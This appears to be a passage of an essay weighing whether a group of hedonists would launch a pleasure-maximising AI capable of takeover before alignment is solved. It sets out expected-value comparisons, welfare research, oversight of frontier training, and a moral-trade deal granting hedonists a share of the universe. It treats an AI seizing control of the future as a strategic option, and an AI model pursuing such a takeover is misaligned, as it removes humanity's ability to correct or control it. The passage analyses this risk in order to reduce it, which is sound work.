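Researchers could still study pleasure as a goal without building anything that could take over. They could investigate how to recognise valence, or train small models to care about welfare and see what kind of character results. This work would replace some of the invented numbers with better estimates. The hedonist launches when *q*, the chance that a pleasure goal reverses, is 0.01, but at 0.03 launching is worth only 5 − 3 = 2, the same as waiting. Evidence that *q* is above 0.03 would persuade even a convinced hedonist to wait.

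The research would also be useful if alignment succeeded. People with an aligned AI would still want to know whether animals and digital minds were suffering, and a test too crude to give an AI as a goal to maximise might still detect obvious misery.

This research could also do harm, because an exact description of pleasure and pain would help anyone who wanted to threaten others with pain. It is also hard to distinguish research from preparation for a launch. Anthropic's new rule has a similar weakness. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. An outside body could decide in advance how large an experimental model may be and which results researchers should keep private. Those limits would be easier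 to enforce than a promise about what a group would do in an emergency.

### A deal between hedonists and everyone else

Hedonists could also try to make waiting more attractive to themselves. In moral trade, people with different values each give up something they care about less in return for something they care about more. Suppose hedonists agree not to launch, and everyone else agrees that, if alignment succeeds, the AI will turn a share *s* of the universe into hedonium. The hedonist's value for an aligned future rises from 10 to 10 + 90*s*, so waiting beats launching when

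0.2 × (10 + 90*s*) > 4,

which means that *s* must be more than one ninth. Even a pluralist who felt the loss of every galaxy would still value such a future at about 89 instead of 100. Waiting would be worth about 18 to them, and a launch −0.75. Bostrom's human preserve is a much more one-sided version of this bargain.

Most people might not mind giving up more than a ninth, because ordinary human values need so few resources. One participant in a discussion of utilitarian AI guessed that utilitarians with 5% of the influence might get more than half of what they want. Another doubted this, because a person who could be happy with one planet may still demand half the universe if they have half the power.

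Finnveden and colleagues' argument about lasting goals gives some hope that people could enforce a deal, because the technology that would let an AI keep a bad goal for millions of years would also let it keep a treaty. The deal would take effect only if alignment succeeded, so people would have an AI they could trust to carry it out.

But if hedonists ask for galaxies in return for not launching, they are making a threat, and giving in would encourage other groups to prepare something equally frightening. Forethought expects that blackmail could remain a problem even with advanced AI. A safer arrangement would base each group's share on how many people hold its values and give nothing extra for the ability to do harm. Hedonists might get less than a ninth under this arrangement, but they would also face less opposition, and a world with fewer secret projects would probably have a better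 chance of solving alignment.

Some concessions would sacrifice very little of what hedonists value. One forum commenter suggested letting the happy minds switch themselves off. Hardly any would, so total pleasure would barely fall, but people who care about consent would find the future much more acceptable. The option might also reassure people who worry most about suffering, since minds that were in pain by mistake could switch themselves off, as long as their designer had made them capable of wanting to.
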